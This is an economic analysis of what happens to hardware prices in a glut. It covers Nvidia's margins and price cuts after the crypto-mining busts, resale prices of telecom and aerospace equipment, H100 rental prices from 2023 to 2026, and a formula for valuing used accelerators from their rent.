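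In the next quarter, which ended on 31 July 2022, gaming revenue dropped 44% to $2.04 billion. *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* attributes this mainly to lower "sell-in", meaning Nvidia's sales to card makers and distributors. The company also introduced pricing programmes for these partners. In these programmes, a vendor typically refunds part of what partners paid for their stock so they can cut prices without making a loss.

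Open price cuts came later and affected only the most expensive cards. In July, Tom's Hardware saw signs that Nvidia was letting partners charge less for three of them. *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*, also from Tom's Hardware, reported that the price of the RTX 3090 Ti had fallen from $1,999 to $1,099 by mid-September, a 1.8-fold gain in FLOP/s per dollar. Nvidia had launched that card earlier that year and priced it for a boom. Models from the RTX 3050 to the RTX 3070 were still selling above their list prices.

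Price cuts on new cards also limit what sellers can charge for used ones. In August a new RTX 3090 Ti was available for $1,100, less than the average eBay price of $1,247. By September the eBay average had fallen to $1,117.

Nvidia stayed profitable in both slumps and did not cut its spending. In the January 2019 quarter, operating profit fell to $294 million, while operating expenses, which include research, were 25% higher than a year before. In the July 2022 quarter, operating profit fell to $499 million, while operating expenses were 38% higher than a year before on the company's adjusted measure.

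### Inventory charges and price cuts

Nvidia's reported gross margin fell from 65.5% to 43.5% in the July 2022 quarter, mostly because of a write-down. With unit costs unchanged, it would have taken a 39% price cut to lower the margin that much, and Nvidia did not cut prices by that amount.

According to its fiscal 2019 annual report, Nvidia subtracts rebates to resellers, which act as price cuts, from its revenue and adds write-downs to its costs.

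Suppose Nvidia has a chip that cost $300 and normally sells for $600. It concludes that nobody will buy the chip and writes off the full $300. Its gross margin falls immediately, although the price has not changed. A year later a customer buys the chip for $450, a 25% discount. Because Nvidia has already written off the cost, it records a 100% gross margin on the sale. A write-down can therefore lower the gross margin before any discount and raise it later when the chip sells for less than its normal price.

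After the 2018 bust, Nvidia sold inventory it had already written off, which added about one percentage point to its gross margin in the quarter to October 2019, according to BitcoinMiningStock's summary of the earnings call, *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2020 Earnings Call*.

Nvidia's July 2022 charge came to $1.34 billion. About $570 million covered inventory it already held, and about $650 million covered components and capacity it had promised to buy but no longer needed, including cancellation penalties. The other $122 million was for warranties. In a statement released with the preliminary results, finance chief Colette Kress blamed long-term commitments the company had made during severe shortages (Nvidia, 2022).

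The charge cut gross margin by 20 percentage points on revenue of $6.70 billion. Without it, gross margin would have been about 63.5%, only two points lower than in the previous quarter. If lower prices caused all of that fall and unit costs didn't change, Nvidia's prices fell by 5.6% on average. If Nvidia cut prices only on gaming products, those prices fell by about 16%.

Nvidia could have cut gaming prices by more than this. Data-centre products rose from 45% to 57% of revenue in that quarter, and if they had higher margins than gaming products, the shift would have hidden some of the effect of the price cuts. But there is no sign in the accounts that Nvidia's own gaming prices fell nearly as much as prices on eBay.

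The 2018 bust looks similar. Nvidia's gross margin fell from 60.4% to 54.7% in the quarter to January 2019, when it took a charge of about $128 million for unwanted memory, boards and other parts. It had taken a $57 million charge the quarter before. Without these charges, the margin would have fallen from 62.2% to 60.5%, which corresponds to a price cut of about 4% at constant cost. Nvidia's 2025 margin needs the same correction, because the company took a $4.5 billion charge that year for unsold stock of the H20, a chip that export rules had shut out of China.

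Margins recovered quickly once the charges passed. Nvidia (2020) reported a margin of 64.9% for the quarter to January 2020, more than ten percentage points higher than a year earlier. In August 2022 the company forecast that its margin would return to 62.4% in the next quarter, even though it expected gaming sales to fall again.

### Prices of the next generation

Nvidia's next mid-range card after the 2018 bust was the RTX 2060, which launched in January 2019 at $349. Nvidia said on its *NVDA Q4 2019 Earnings Call* that the card was 60% faster than the GTX 1060. The GTX 1060 had launched two and a half years earlier at a list price of $250, so speed per dollar at list prices had risen by only 15%. That is about 6% a year, far below the long-run trend of about 33%. The gain was 37% when measured against the $300 that a GTX 1060 typically cost in July 2018.

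Turing, the generation that included the RTX 2060, did not sell as well as Nvidia had hoped. Nvidia said in its annual report that sales of some of the most expensive models were lower than expected for a new design. It had raised prices while many people could still buy cheap older cards.

The second bust gives a clearer comparison because both generations have corresponding models. Nvidia rated the RTX 3080 at about 30 trillion 32-bit operations per second and the RTX 4080 at 49 trillion. It rated the RTX 3090 at 36 trillion and the RTX 4090 at 83 trillion. The launch and shop prices below come from Tom's Hardware's *Retail Nvidia RTX 30-Series GPU Prices Are on the Rise*.

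| Card and price | Price | Billion FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080, list price | $700 | 43 |
| RTX 3080, used, October 2022 | $562 | 53 |
| RTX 4080, list price | $1,200 | 41 |
| RTX 4080, cheapest in shops, November 2022 | $1,477 | 33 |
| RTX 3090, list price | $1,500 | 24 |
| RTX 3090, used, October 2022 | $812 | 44 |
| RTX 4090, list price | $1,600 | 52 |
| RTX 4090, cheapest in shops, November 2022 | $2,199 | 38 |

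With the RTX 4080, Nvidia returned almost exactly to the old price per unit of speed by charging proportionally more for a faster chip. At its list price, the RTX 4090 offered more than twice the FLOP/s per dollar of the RTX 3090. But shops charged nearly $600 above that price, and the gain in games was much smaller than the specifications suggest. Tom's Hardware's frames-per-dollar figures imply that the RTX 4090 ran games only about 17% faster than the RTX 3090 in its tests.

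High launch prices for the new cards may also have helped sell the remaining old ones, though whether Nvidia intended this is a guess. New RTX 30 cards were at their cheapest only briefly. By late November 2022, shop prices for the RTX 3090 and RTX 3090 Ti had risen by more than 30% in a month. Tom's Hardware suspected that part of the rise was retailers preparing for Black Friday "discounts", but it also thought that supply had started to shrink to match demand. It found that used prices of nearly all RTX 30 cards rose that month too.

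The RTX 4090 dropped to about $1,550 in June 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. At that price it delivered about 54 billion FLOP/s per dollar, the same as a used RTX 3080 eight months earlier. The glut had therefore put buyers of used cards less than a year ahead of people who waited for the new design and could afford to pay nearly three times as much per card. By the end of 2023 the RTX 4090 cost more than $2,000 again, mainly because new export restrictions had led some people to hoard it.

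### What carries over to data-centre chips

If demand for accelerators fell, Nvidia would probably still prefer selling fewer chips to cutting prices, but this would be harder to do than it was with gaming cards. Gaming cards passed through card makers, distributors and shops, so Nvidia could stop deliveries for a quarter while shoppers bought the existing stock. Large customers order accelerators well in advance at set prices, and two direct customers brought in more than a third of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. A slump would begin with those customers asking to delay or cancel orders. Something similar happened, for reasons unrelated to mining, in the quarter to January 2019, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell by 14% and several deals did not close because customers had become cautious.

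Nvidia's own prices also have more room to fall. In both mining booms, much of the extra money buyers paid went to shops and resellers, so the street price of a card could halve in the bust with little effect on Nvidia's margin. The AI boom has raised Nvidia's own margin to about 75%. If that margin fell to 63.5%, its level in July 2022 excluding the charge, and unit costs stayed the same, Nvidia's prices would drop by nearly a third.

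Many separate owners sold mining cards on eBay, and none of them had to worry that selling one more card would lower the market price. If AI demand collapsed, a hyperscaler with hundreds of thousands of accelerators would have to consider how its sales affected the price. It could afford to keep its chips, but a neocloud with loans to repay might have less choice.

Anyone with a desktop computer could use a former mining card, and gamers had spent more than a year unable to buy a card at a reasonable price. Their demand kept used prices from falling as low as mining income alone would have taken them. An accelerator built into a rack with its own cooling and networking has far fewer possible buyers, as is common with specialised equipment. But if training stopped, owners could use many of these chips for inference without selling or moving them. While inference customers are waiting for capacity,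 their demand could support chip prices as gamers' demand did in 2022.

Nvidia also had data-centre revenue to help pay for research through the 2022 slump in gaming. That revenue rose by 1% in the quarter when gaming revenue fell by 44%. Nvidia now gets most of its revenue from data centres, and it has no other business large enough to help pay for research through a slump there.

Nvidia's purchase commitments are also larger than in 2022, even relative to its revenue. In July 2022 it had $9.2 billion of outstanding obligations to suppliers, about 1.4 times its revenue for the quarter. The $390 billion of supply commitments in late 2026 is about 3.4 times quarterly revenue. The $650 million charge for unneeded purchases in 2022 equalled about 7% of the obligations outstanding at the end of that quarter. The same share of $390 billion would be about $27 billion, though Nvidia could avoid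 some of that loss by taking delivery of the components and selling the finished chips at a discount.

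## Used equipment after the telecom crash and the aerospace cutbacks

Gamers bought many of the graphics cards that cryptocurrency miners no longer needed. More specialised equipment can be harder to resell, because the companies that could use it may all be in the industry that has just stopped buying. Telecom companies had this problem in 2001, and manufacturers of aircraft and missiles had it in the 1990s.

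### How orders for network equipment collapsed

Cisco makes routers and switches, which direct traffic across computer networks. It sold about 80% of all routers in 2001. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001), some customers waited months for certain products during the boom. A former Cisco manager told the newspaper that some of them ordered the same equipment two or three times to get it on time. These duplicate orders made demand look larger than it was. Cisco (2001) said it had kept adding stock and capacity to meet demand.

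Then many internet start-ups failed and telephone companies cut their spending. In February 2001 Cisco expected sales to fall by at most 5% in the quarter to April, compared with the previous quarter. In April it forecast a fall of about 30% (IT World Canada, *Cisco slashes Q3 estimates, takes $3.7 billion (U.S.) charge*). Sales fell 30%, from $6.75 billion to $4.73 billion, and another 9% in the following quarter (CNN Money, *Cisco's profit slides*, 2001). A long waiting list for AI chips, like one for routers, is therefore weak evidence that demand will last.

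### Cisco's gross margin and its unsold stock

Cisco took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase commitments in the quarter ending April 2001, and reversed $187 million of it the next quarter. The table shows its gross margin before, during and after the glut, calculated from its quarterly and annual reports.

| Quarter ending | Sales | Reported gross margin | Without the charge and reversal |
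|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | $4.93 billion | 64.3% | – |
| January 2001 | $6.75 billion | 61.8% | – |
| April 2001 | $4.73 billion | 6.9% | 54.5% |
| July 2001 | $4.30 billion | 56.7% | 52.3% |
| January 2002 | $4.82 billion | 61.7% | – |
| April 2002 | $4.82 billion | 63.6% | – |

The charge explains most of the drop in margin to the 6.9% that Cisco (2001) reported for April. Excluding the charge and its reversal, the margin fell from 61.8% in Cisco's January 2001 report to 52.3% in its July report. If lower prices had caused all of that fall and unit costs had stayed the same, Cisco's prices would have dropped by about 20%. The actual price cuts were probably smaller, because in its annual report Cisco (2001) blames lower volumes, higher production costs and a different mix of products as well as pressure on prices from competitors.

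By the quarter to January 2002, Cisco's gross margin had recovered to 61.7%, although its sales were 29% lower than a year before (Cisco, 2002). In its report for April 2002, the margin was close to its level two years earlier. A steady margin doesn't prove that prices held, because component costs may have fallen too, and Cisco may have used parts it had already written off. But Cisco could not have cut its prices by two-thirds and kept that margin unless its costs had also fallen by about two-thirds.

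Unlike Nvidia in its two slumps, Cisco cut its research spending, which was 15% lower in the January 2002 quarter than a year earlier.

Little of Cisco's surplus stock reached buyers. By the end of July 2001, the company had scrapped $105 million of it, used $49 million of it in its own products and sold $89 million of it, apparently for only about $9 million. Cisco had also set aside $329 million for purchase commitments that it then settled, apparently for about $200 million. The head of Cisco's New Zealand business told Computerworld New Zealand that the excess consisted of components, not finished products, and that Cisco would not put them back on the market.

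### Nearly new equipment at a fraction of its price

Most of the cheap equipment on the market came from Cisco's customers. *Net Bargains on Auction Block* (Los Angeles Times, July 2001) reported that much surplus telecom equipment was selling for 30 to 40 cents on the dollar, or less. The table lists that article's examples, two prices the Associated Press (2001) reported for one router, and an auction result from Computerworld New Zealand.

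| Equipment | Date | Price new or stated value | Resale price | Resale price as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Cisco router | Early 2000 | $10,200 | $3,500–4,000 | 34–39% |
| The same router | March 2001 | $10,200 | $2,500–3,000 | 25–29% |
| Equipment in a phone company's regional centre | 2001 | About $4 million | $1.7 million | 43% |
| Assets of NorthPoint, an internet access company | 2001 | Over $500 million | $135 million | Under 27% |
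| One Cisco AS5300 access server | 2001 | $50,000 | $4,200 | 8% |

Used routers were already cheap before the crash. In March 2001, a used router sold for about 73% less than a new one, but only about 27% less than a used one had a year earlier. The crash therefore let a dollar buy about 1.4 times as much on the used market as before. Comparing used prices with new ones overstates that gain, putting it at 3.7 times. In 2009, long after the glut, Network Computing's *Psst, Wanna Buy Some Used Networking Gear?* still gave 50% to 70% off list price as the typical discount on used network equipment.

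Installation reduces the saving further. The phone company in the table had paid $4 million for the equipment in each regional centre and another $2–3 million to install it and build out the centre. Some of its switches were so new that they had never been turned on. A buyer who paid $1.7 million for the equipment and the same $2–3 million for installation would have spent $3.7–4.7 million instead of $6–7 million. That buyer would have got 1.5 to 1.6 times as much capacity per dollar as the phone company, compared with 2.4 times on the equipment alone.

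### Used equipment as competition for new

Customers could benefit from the glut without buying anything used. The Los Angeles Times reported that large phone companies such as Sprint and AT&T used the availability of second-hand equipment to negotiate lower prices for new hardware. In *Good Stuff Cheap*, a CIO magazine feature written after the crash, a used-equipment dealer said that vendors start cutting their prices as soon as a customer mentions used equipment.

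Used equipment also replaced some new sales. Time Warner Telecom bought the assets of GST Telecom, a bankrupt rival, for $690 million, which gave it all the switches it needed for the foreseeable future.

Cisco seems to have suffered less from this than Lucent and Nortel, which depended more on phone companies. A Cisco spokesman told the Associated Press that internet start-ups had accounted for only a fraction of its sales, and an outside analyst agreed that the company would probably be safe. In May 2001, *A Tough Outlook for Cisco* (Shread, 2001) counted about 2,400 Cisco items on eBay but called this only a small part of the company's business.

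IT World Canada's *Used gear in demand* cites an estimate that the whole market for used network equipment was worth nearly $2 billion a year. If that equipment sold for a third of its original price, it would have cost nearly $6 billion new. Manufacturers lost less than that in sales, because some buyers could not have paid full price. One of them told CIO that he relied on used equipment because he couldn't afford it new, and that he had bought a $10,000 server for $3,000.

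Vendors also found ways to make used equipment less attractive. A property company's head of computing told CIO magazine that Cisco wanted as much as $6,000 to inspect each used machine before supporting it, and up to $3,150 a year for a new software licence. With both fees at their maximum, the router that cost $10,200 new and about $2,750 used would have cost $11,900 in the first year if bought used. Cisco still requires an inspection and a valid licence before it will sell a support contract for second-hand equipment. Cisco says it also began selling refurbished equipment itself in 2001. A chip vendor that controls software and support could use the same methods.

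### Loans from sellers to buyers

Some of the failed companies had bought their equipment through vendor financing, in which the manufacturer lends the customer the purchase price or leases out the equipment. The manufacturer usually keeps a claim on the equipment in case the customer stops paying.

Suppose a vendor makes equipment for $3.5 million and sells it for $10 million to a start-up, lending it the full price. The vendor reports a gross margin of 65%. The start-up repays $1 million and then fails, so the vendor takes the equipment back and resells it for $3 million. The vendor has received $4 million in total, only $500,000 more than its production cost, and the resold equipment now competes with the vendor's new products at 70% below the original price.

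The loss is much larger if the vendor also lends money for other expenses. With a loan of $20 million and the same repayments, the vendor would lose $9.5 million. Cisco's head of financing told the Los Angeles Times that loans for more than the price of the equipment were typical in the industry. Shareholders claimed in a lawsuit that Cisco's loans were often more than double the cost of the equipment, and that Cisco knew many borrowers were not creditworthy. Cisco called the suit groundless.

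In May 2001 Cisco had $800 million in outstanding loans to customers and had set aside $700 million against defaults. The loans equalled only about 4% of its sales that fiscal year, so they were probably not the main reason for its slump. But Cisco had promised customers another $1.9 billion in loans if they met certain conditions. A vendor that stops lending during a slump also loses the sales those loans would have paid for. Nvidia has a similar exposure because it has given guarantees to some of its customers.

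Equipment reached the market quickly after defaults because lenders had little use for routers. One dealer told the Associated Press that a quarter of his stock came from internet companies that had defaulted on leases or declared bankruptcy. Hewlett-Packard refurbished leased and repossessed machines in its own warehouse, then sold some of them to brokers and companies.

### What closed aerospace plants got for their machines

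Evidence on used equipment prices from the telecom crash is mostly anecdotal and doesn't separate the effect of the glut from that of age. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) has much better data, from three aerospace plants in southern California that shut down or wound down after the Cold War. US defence purchases of aerospace equipment more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then returned to their 1977 level by 1995.

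The plants sold more than 20,000 lots to over 1,200 buyers for $18.7 million. For 129 of the most valuable lots, all from one plant, the owner also supplied the original price and purchase date. These lots brought in $7.1 million. Ramey and Shapiro converted each original price into current dollars and estimated how much value the equipment lost with age and how much it lost for other reasons. Without some minor terms, their equation is

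sale price = (1 − a) × I × exp(−0.090t + 0.0013t²),

where I is the original cost in current dollars, t is the age in years and a is the discount for that type of equipment. A ten-year-old machine tool that would cost $100,000 new is worth about $46,000 after allowing for age. With a discount of 63%, it sells for about $17,000.

| Type of equipment | Number of lots | Discount after allowing for age |
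|---|---|---|
| Forklifts and similar | 6 | 42% |
| Machine tools | 99 | 63% |
| Measuring instruments | 7 | 63% |
| Miscellaneous | 8 | 69% |
| Gantry profilers | 7 | 84% |
| Large structural equipment | 2 | 96% |

On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost after allowing for age. This excludes the two structural items, which were costly to dismantle. The most specialised machines generally sold at the largest discounts. Gantry profilers, which are at least 75 feet long and cut large pieces of wing and fuselage, have little use outside aerospace, while many businesses can use a forklift. Most equipment categories contain only a few items, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

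Buyers saved less than 72%, because they typically paid the auction company another 10% and had to move and reinstall the machines. Poor quality probably doesn't explain the low prices. The plants were among the last their owners closed, the owners sold everything in them, and people in the industry described the equipment as well maintained and the technology as slow to change.

### Selling when the likely buyers have no money

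Suppose a machine could earn $60,000 over its remaining life at an aerospace company but only $25,000 at a general metal workshop. Normally, competing aerospace companies would bid the price up towards $60,000. If all of them are short of money at once, the workshop gets the machine for about $25,000, even though an aerospace company could still earn more with it.

Ramey and Shapiro's results fit this explanation. Other aerospace companies bought 24% of the equipment by value, about 30 times their share of national equipment spending. Machinery dealers and metalworking firms bought about half. Aerospace buyers paid about 40% more than other buyers for comparable equipment, and almost twice as much for the newest machine tools.

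The seller's finances seem to have mattered too. One plant's owner had plenty of cash and spent four months negotiating private sales before holding an auction. Aerospace companies bought 32% of what the plant sold. Another plant's owner was heavily in debt and sold everything at auction, where aerospace companies bought only 4.6%. The two plants had similar equipment, so Ramey and Shapiro attribute the difference to the indebted owner's impatience. Equipment sold privately fetched about 55% more than at auction, although part of that reflects the larger number of aerospace buyers.

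A shortage of money doesn't explain all of the 28-cent figure. The fall in defence orders also reduced what the machines could earn for any aerospace company that bought them. The economist Todd Pulvino ran a similar calculation for Ramey and Shapiro using 391 sales of used aircraft from 1978 to 1991, when air travel was growing. After allowing for age, he found a discount of only 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. But airlines can easily fly an aircraft to a new owner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slump.

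### Equipment that owners kept

Many owners refuse to sell at such prices. ICG Communications, a bankrupt phone company, collected bids for seven large Lucent switches and then said it might keep them. Lucent kept some of the equipment it put up for auction because nobody offered the minimum price. In aerospace, one facility ran at very low production for almost a decade without selling its machines. Ramey and Shapiro argue that this may have been sensible, since an owner who sells at a large discount must pay the full price to start again.

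A low auction price may apply to very few units. The AS5300 that sold for $4,200 was a single machine, and two others on eBay could be bought immediately only for $10,000. A broker told CIO that he had offered the phone company Qwest $9 million for a warehouse of equipment worth $50 million, but Qwest wanted $22 million.

If the owners of 100,000 machines sell 5,000 of them at 30% of the original price, the buyers get more than three times as much capacity per dollar as the original buyers did. But someone who wants 50,000 machines would have to pay enough to persuade the other owners to sell.

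### Applying the two cases to AI chips

An accelerator is less specialised than a gantry profiler in that the same chip can train or run many different models, but few companies outside AI need one. Buyers' familiarity with the equipment also matters. An auctioneer told the Los Angeles Times that he easily sold switches from Nortel and Lucent but couldn't find a buyer for $2.4 million of advanced switches from a smaller manufacturer. Nvidia's widely used chips would probably be easier to resell than an accelerator that few companies have worked with.

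In the $50 billion data centre described earlier, computing equipment costs $34 billion. If used equipment of the same speed sold for 30% of its original price, a buyer who had to build such a site would pay $26.2 billion in total. Each dollar would then buy 1.9 times as much computing as before, compared with 3.3 times for the equipment alone. Buying a failed company's whole data centre would avoid the cost of moving the equipment and could make the building cheaper too.

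Owners of accelerators can rent them to distant customers without moving them, which aerospace manufacturers could not do with their equipment. Companies that lack the power or cooling for a rack of accelerators can still use one over the internet. If training stopped, much of the surplus might therefore appear as cheaper rental hours rather than as used chips for sale.

Part of any discount on used accelerators would reflect improvements in newer chips. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a two-year-old chip has to sell for about 45% of its original price to match a new one on performance per dollar, even in a healthy market. If it sold for 30%, the glut would have lowered its price by about a third. Fast progress also makes it expensive to keep idle chips in the hope of a recovery, though less so if a halt slowed new designs.

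A halt to training would leave AI companies with fewer uses for their chips, but not necessarily short of money. They would still have revenue from inference, and some could buy chips from weaker competitors to run it. A fire sale like the one in telecom would be more likely if investors and lenders also withdrew, forcing neoclouds to sell when the companies best able to use their chips could not afford them.

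## The rental price of Nvidia's H100 from 2023 to 2026

If surplus accelerators mostly reach other users as rented hours, a fall in demand should show up early in rental prices. Several companies have recorded rental prices for Nvidia's H100 since 2023. An hour cost more than $8 during the 2023 shortage and about $2 a year later, and the price rose again in 2026. The H100 stayed the same, so none of these changes came from improvements to the chip.

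### Several prices for the same hour

In mid-October 2026 an hour on an H100 cost anywhere from $2.74 to $5.97, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Price per hour |
|---|---|
| Index of completed neocloud rentals, 16 October | $2.74 |
| Median of 36 advertised on-demand prices, 12–18 October | $3.53 |
| Nebius, on-demand list price from 1 October | $4.50 |
| Amazon Capacity Blocks, October | $5.97 |

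The two lower figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which warns against comparing them directly. The index measures the prices customers paid, giving more weight to high-volume rentals, while the median measures providers' asking prices. The rates for Nebius, a neocloud, come from Asianet Newsable. The Amazon price is for capacity that customers reserve in advance and comes from Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?*.

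Ornn, a start-up, publishes an index of short-term rents and also arranges rentals. Its competitor Silicon Data combines prices from about 100 sources and takes no part in rental deals, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*.

SemiAnalysis measures H100 rental prices in two ways. Its composite index, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, is an hourly average of prices across the cloud market that gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds. SemiAnalysis also surveys more than 100 companies each month about one-year contracts. Its article *The Great GPU Shortage* argues that contract prices are the better guide, because most rentals run for at least six months at privately negotiated prices. Providers usually leave their advertised on-demand prices unchanged for long periods. When demand weakens, their chips sit idle before those prices change, so occupancy is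 the better early sign.

These indices are a poor guide to prices for the largest clusters. Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* cites a report that Google was paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11.20 per chip-hour, roughly twice the short-term price at the time. AI companies pay extra for large, secure clusters, and a training halt would leave those same clusters idle.

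### The shortage of 2023 and the fall of 2024–25

In April 2023, Andreessen Horowitz's *Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute* cited an estimate that demand for computation was ten times the supply. According to *$2 H100s*, a 2024 article by Cheah, a co-founder of an inference company, H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour and rose past $8. By early 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85. That August, customers bidding for a small group of chips for a few days or weeks could pay as little as $1 to $2 an hour.

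The table shows the two SemiAnalysis measures. The range for contracts covers the middle half of the prices in the survey.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| January–March 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| July–September 2024 | $4.44 | $2.15–2.45 |
| January–March 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
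| July 2025 | $2.79 | $1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

By October 2025 the composite index had fallen 57% from its late-2023 level. The midpoint of the contract range fell 44%, from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70. Cheah's figures show a 75% fall, from $8 to $2, in about a year. Prices fell furthest where the shortage had raised them most, and a company with a typical one-year contract had never paid $8. But some start-ups paid well above the survey range. Cheah says providers were then pushing for commitments of three to five years at more than $4 an hour, typically with at least half paid up front.

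*GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that Silicon Data's index fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Amazon cut its H100 prices by about 44% that June. That cut probably explains much of the drop in the composite index, from $3.34 in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.79 in July.

New supply was the main cause of the fall. Customers had waited six months or more for H100s in 2023, and many of those chips came into use in 2024, as more providers entered the market. Companies with long reservations began reselling time they no longer needed. Cheah found that they would rather undercut the main providers than leave chips idle.

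Some training demand also disappeared. Many small companies had planned to train models from scratch, but adapting an existing model became cheaper once Meta and others published good ones for anyone to download. Adapting a model usually took one to four eight-chip servers, while training even a fairly small one took at least 16. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide still needed 16 or more servers for training, and that more than 50 clusters of that size existed. These are one businessman's estimates, but they describe on a small scale what a halt in training would do. Clusters with the fast networking that large training runs need still rented for $2.90 or more, so the loss of small customers hardly affected the top of the market.

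Overall demand for accelerators kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that component spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The fall in rents is therefore good evidence of what happens when supply catches up with demand, but weaker evidence of what would happen if demand collapsed.

### The rise of 2026

In early 2025 Jensen Huang joked that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume, nobody would take a Hopper chip, such as the H100 or the newer H200, even as a gift. SemiAnalysis quoted him when it predicted that rents would keep falling. They fell until October 2025, but one-year H100 contracts then rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour by March 2026.

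SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to inference, especially for AI agents, which call a model many times during long tasks. The memory shortage also contributed. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI companies renewed their old H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market.

The composite index reflected none of this, falling from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so new customers could rent almost nothing at the on-demand prices in the index.

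Ornn's index of short-term rents fell at first. At one point in the first quarter of 2026, H100 and B200 rents were about 23% below their January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that Ornn's B200 price then more than doubled, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. Silicon Data's figures, which iXBT gave in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), show B200 rents rising only 10–20%, from just under $5 in January to $5.50–5.80 in August. Silicon Data's H100 price rose from just under $2 to nearly $3.

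The sharpest fall of the year came in May, when the H200's rental price dropped by about 40% in three weeks, from about $7 to about $4, as customers moved to Blackwell chips, according to Digital Today. Tunguz's figures imply that an H200 had cost only about $3.15 in late April, so it was still more expensive after the fall than a month earlier, although some commentators took the fall as a sign that the shortage was ending. The *ИИ возвращает* article, also using Ornn's data, describes a spike in late May and a fall of only about a quarter. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* reports that the H100's price fell much less, by 3–9% from a peak of $2.94 on 25 May.

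Rents then recovered. Sternstein (2026) wrote on 23 October in Andreessen Horowitz's newsletter *Charts of the Week* that every chip in Ornn's data cost more to rent than at the start of the year. He gave figures for individual chips only in charts, and news reports of those charts give conflicting numbers.

| Chip | Rise since January, Asianet Newsable | Rise since January, *ИИ возвращает* |
|---|---|---|
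| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 | no figure | 9% |

The right-hand column is probably a mistake. Sternstein also compared rents with a straight line that falls to zero over six years and found them 9% to 143% above it, which are exactly the lowest and highest figures in the column. The two comparisons can give very different results. If a chip rents for $4 when new, the line is at $2 after three years. A rent of $3 would then be 50% above the line, even though it had fallen by a quarter.

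Sternstein acknowledges that A100 and H100 rents had spent more time below the line than above it, and that the indices are imperfect. His employer has a stake in the data, since its crypto fund led a $33 million investment in Ornn in June, according to Newcomer.

Other evidence supports the direction of the increases, if not their size. From 1 October, Nebius raised its on-demand prices by 17% for the H100, 20% for the H200, 19% for the B200 and 21% for the B300. In May, PC Gamer quoted Nvidia as saying that H100 rents had risen 20% since January and A100 rents nearly 15%. In November, Colette Kress said that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). However, NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reported that some rents had begun to fall again by the end of that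 month.

The price rise reversed much of renters' earlier gain. On a one-year contract, a dollar bought 1.8 times as much H100 time in October 2025 as in early 2023, but only 1.3 times as much in March 2026. Customers who had signed contracts at the low price kept paying it until those contracts expired.

### What a chip is worth at a given rent

The most a buyer should pay for a used chip is what it can still earn. Let r be the hourly rent, u the share of hours in which somebody rents the chip, c the hourly cost of running it, n the remaining years and d the yearly discount rate, which reflects the return the buyer wants for waiting and taking a risk. If rent stays constant, the chip's value is

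V = 8,760 × (u × r − c) × (1 − (1 + d)⁻ⁿ) / d,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour, is rented 80% of the time, costs $0.60 an hour to power and house, and will last four more years. It earns an average of $2.40 an hour, or $1.80 after running costs, which comes to $15,768 a year. At a discount rate of 15%, four years of that income is worth 2.85 times one year's income, so the chip and its share of the server are worth about $45,000.

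If the rent halves, income falls to $1.20 an hour but the running cost stays at $0.60. The owner keeps a third as much as before, and the chip's value drops to about $15,000. The table applies the same assumptions to other rents.

| Hourly rent | Value of the chip |
|---|---|
| $3.00 | $45,000 |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $32,000 |
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $19,000 |
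| $1.50 | $15,000 |
| $0.75 | $0 |

The 38% rise in contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026 would therefore have raised the value of an H100 by 68%. A given percentage change in rent has a larger percentage effect on the chip's value when rents are closer to running costs.

A value of $45,000 is too high to take literally. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* gives $240,000 as the price of a complete system with eight H100s, or $30,000 per chip, and nobody would pay $45,000 for a used chip if new ones were available for $30,000. The calculation also assumes that the rent will stay at $3 for four years, which few people in the market seem to expect.

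Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* lists estimated August 2026 prices for contracts of different lengths. The hourly price of an H100 was 14% lower on a one-year contract than on a one-month contract, 32% lower on a three-year contract and 40% lower on a five-year contract. If these discounts reflect expected declines in rent, a chip that earns $3 an hour today would earn about $2.59 in its first year, $1.78 in the second and third, and $1.42 in the fourth. The chip would then be worth about $24,000.

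If all of those rents halved, the chip's value would fall 80%, to about $4,700, because it would barely cover its running costs after the first year. By this estimate, someone buying used chips at that point would get five times as much computing capacity per dollar.

These values are rough because Ornn's contract prices are analysts' estimates rather than offers, and customers may also get a discount simply for committing. An owner might also be able to sell the chip after four years. CloudRift assumes a resale value of 20%, which would add about $3,400 today, but resale value is less certain in a glut, when many other owners are also selling.

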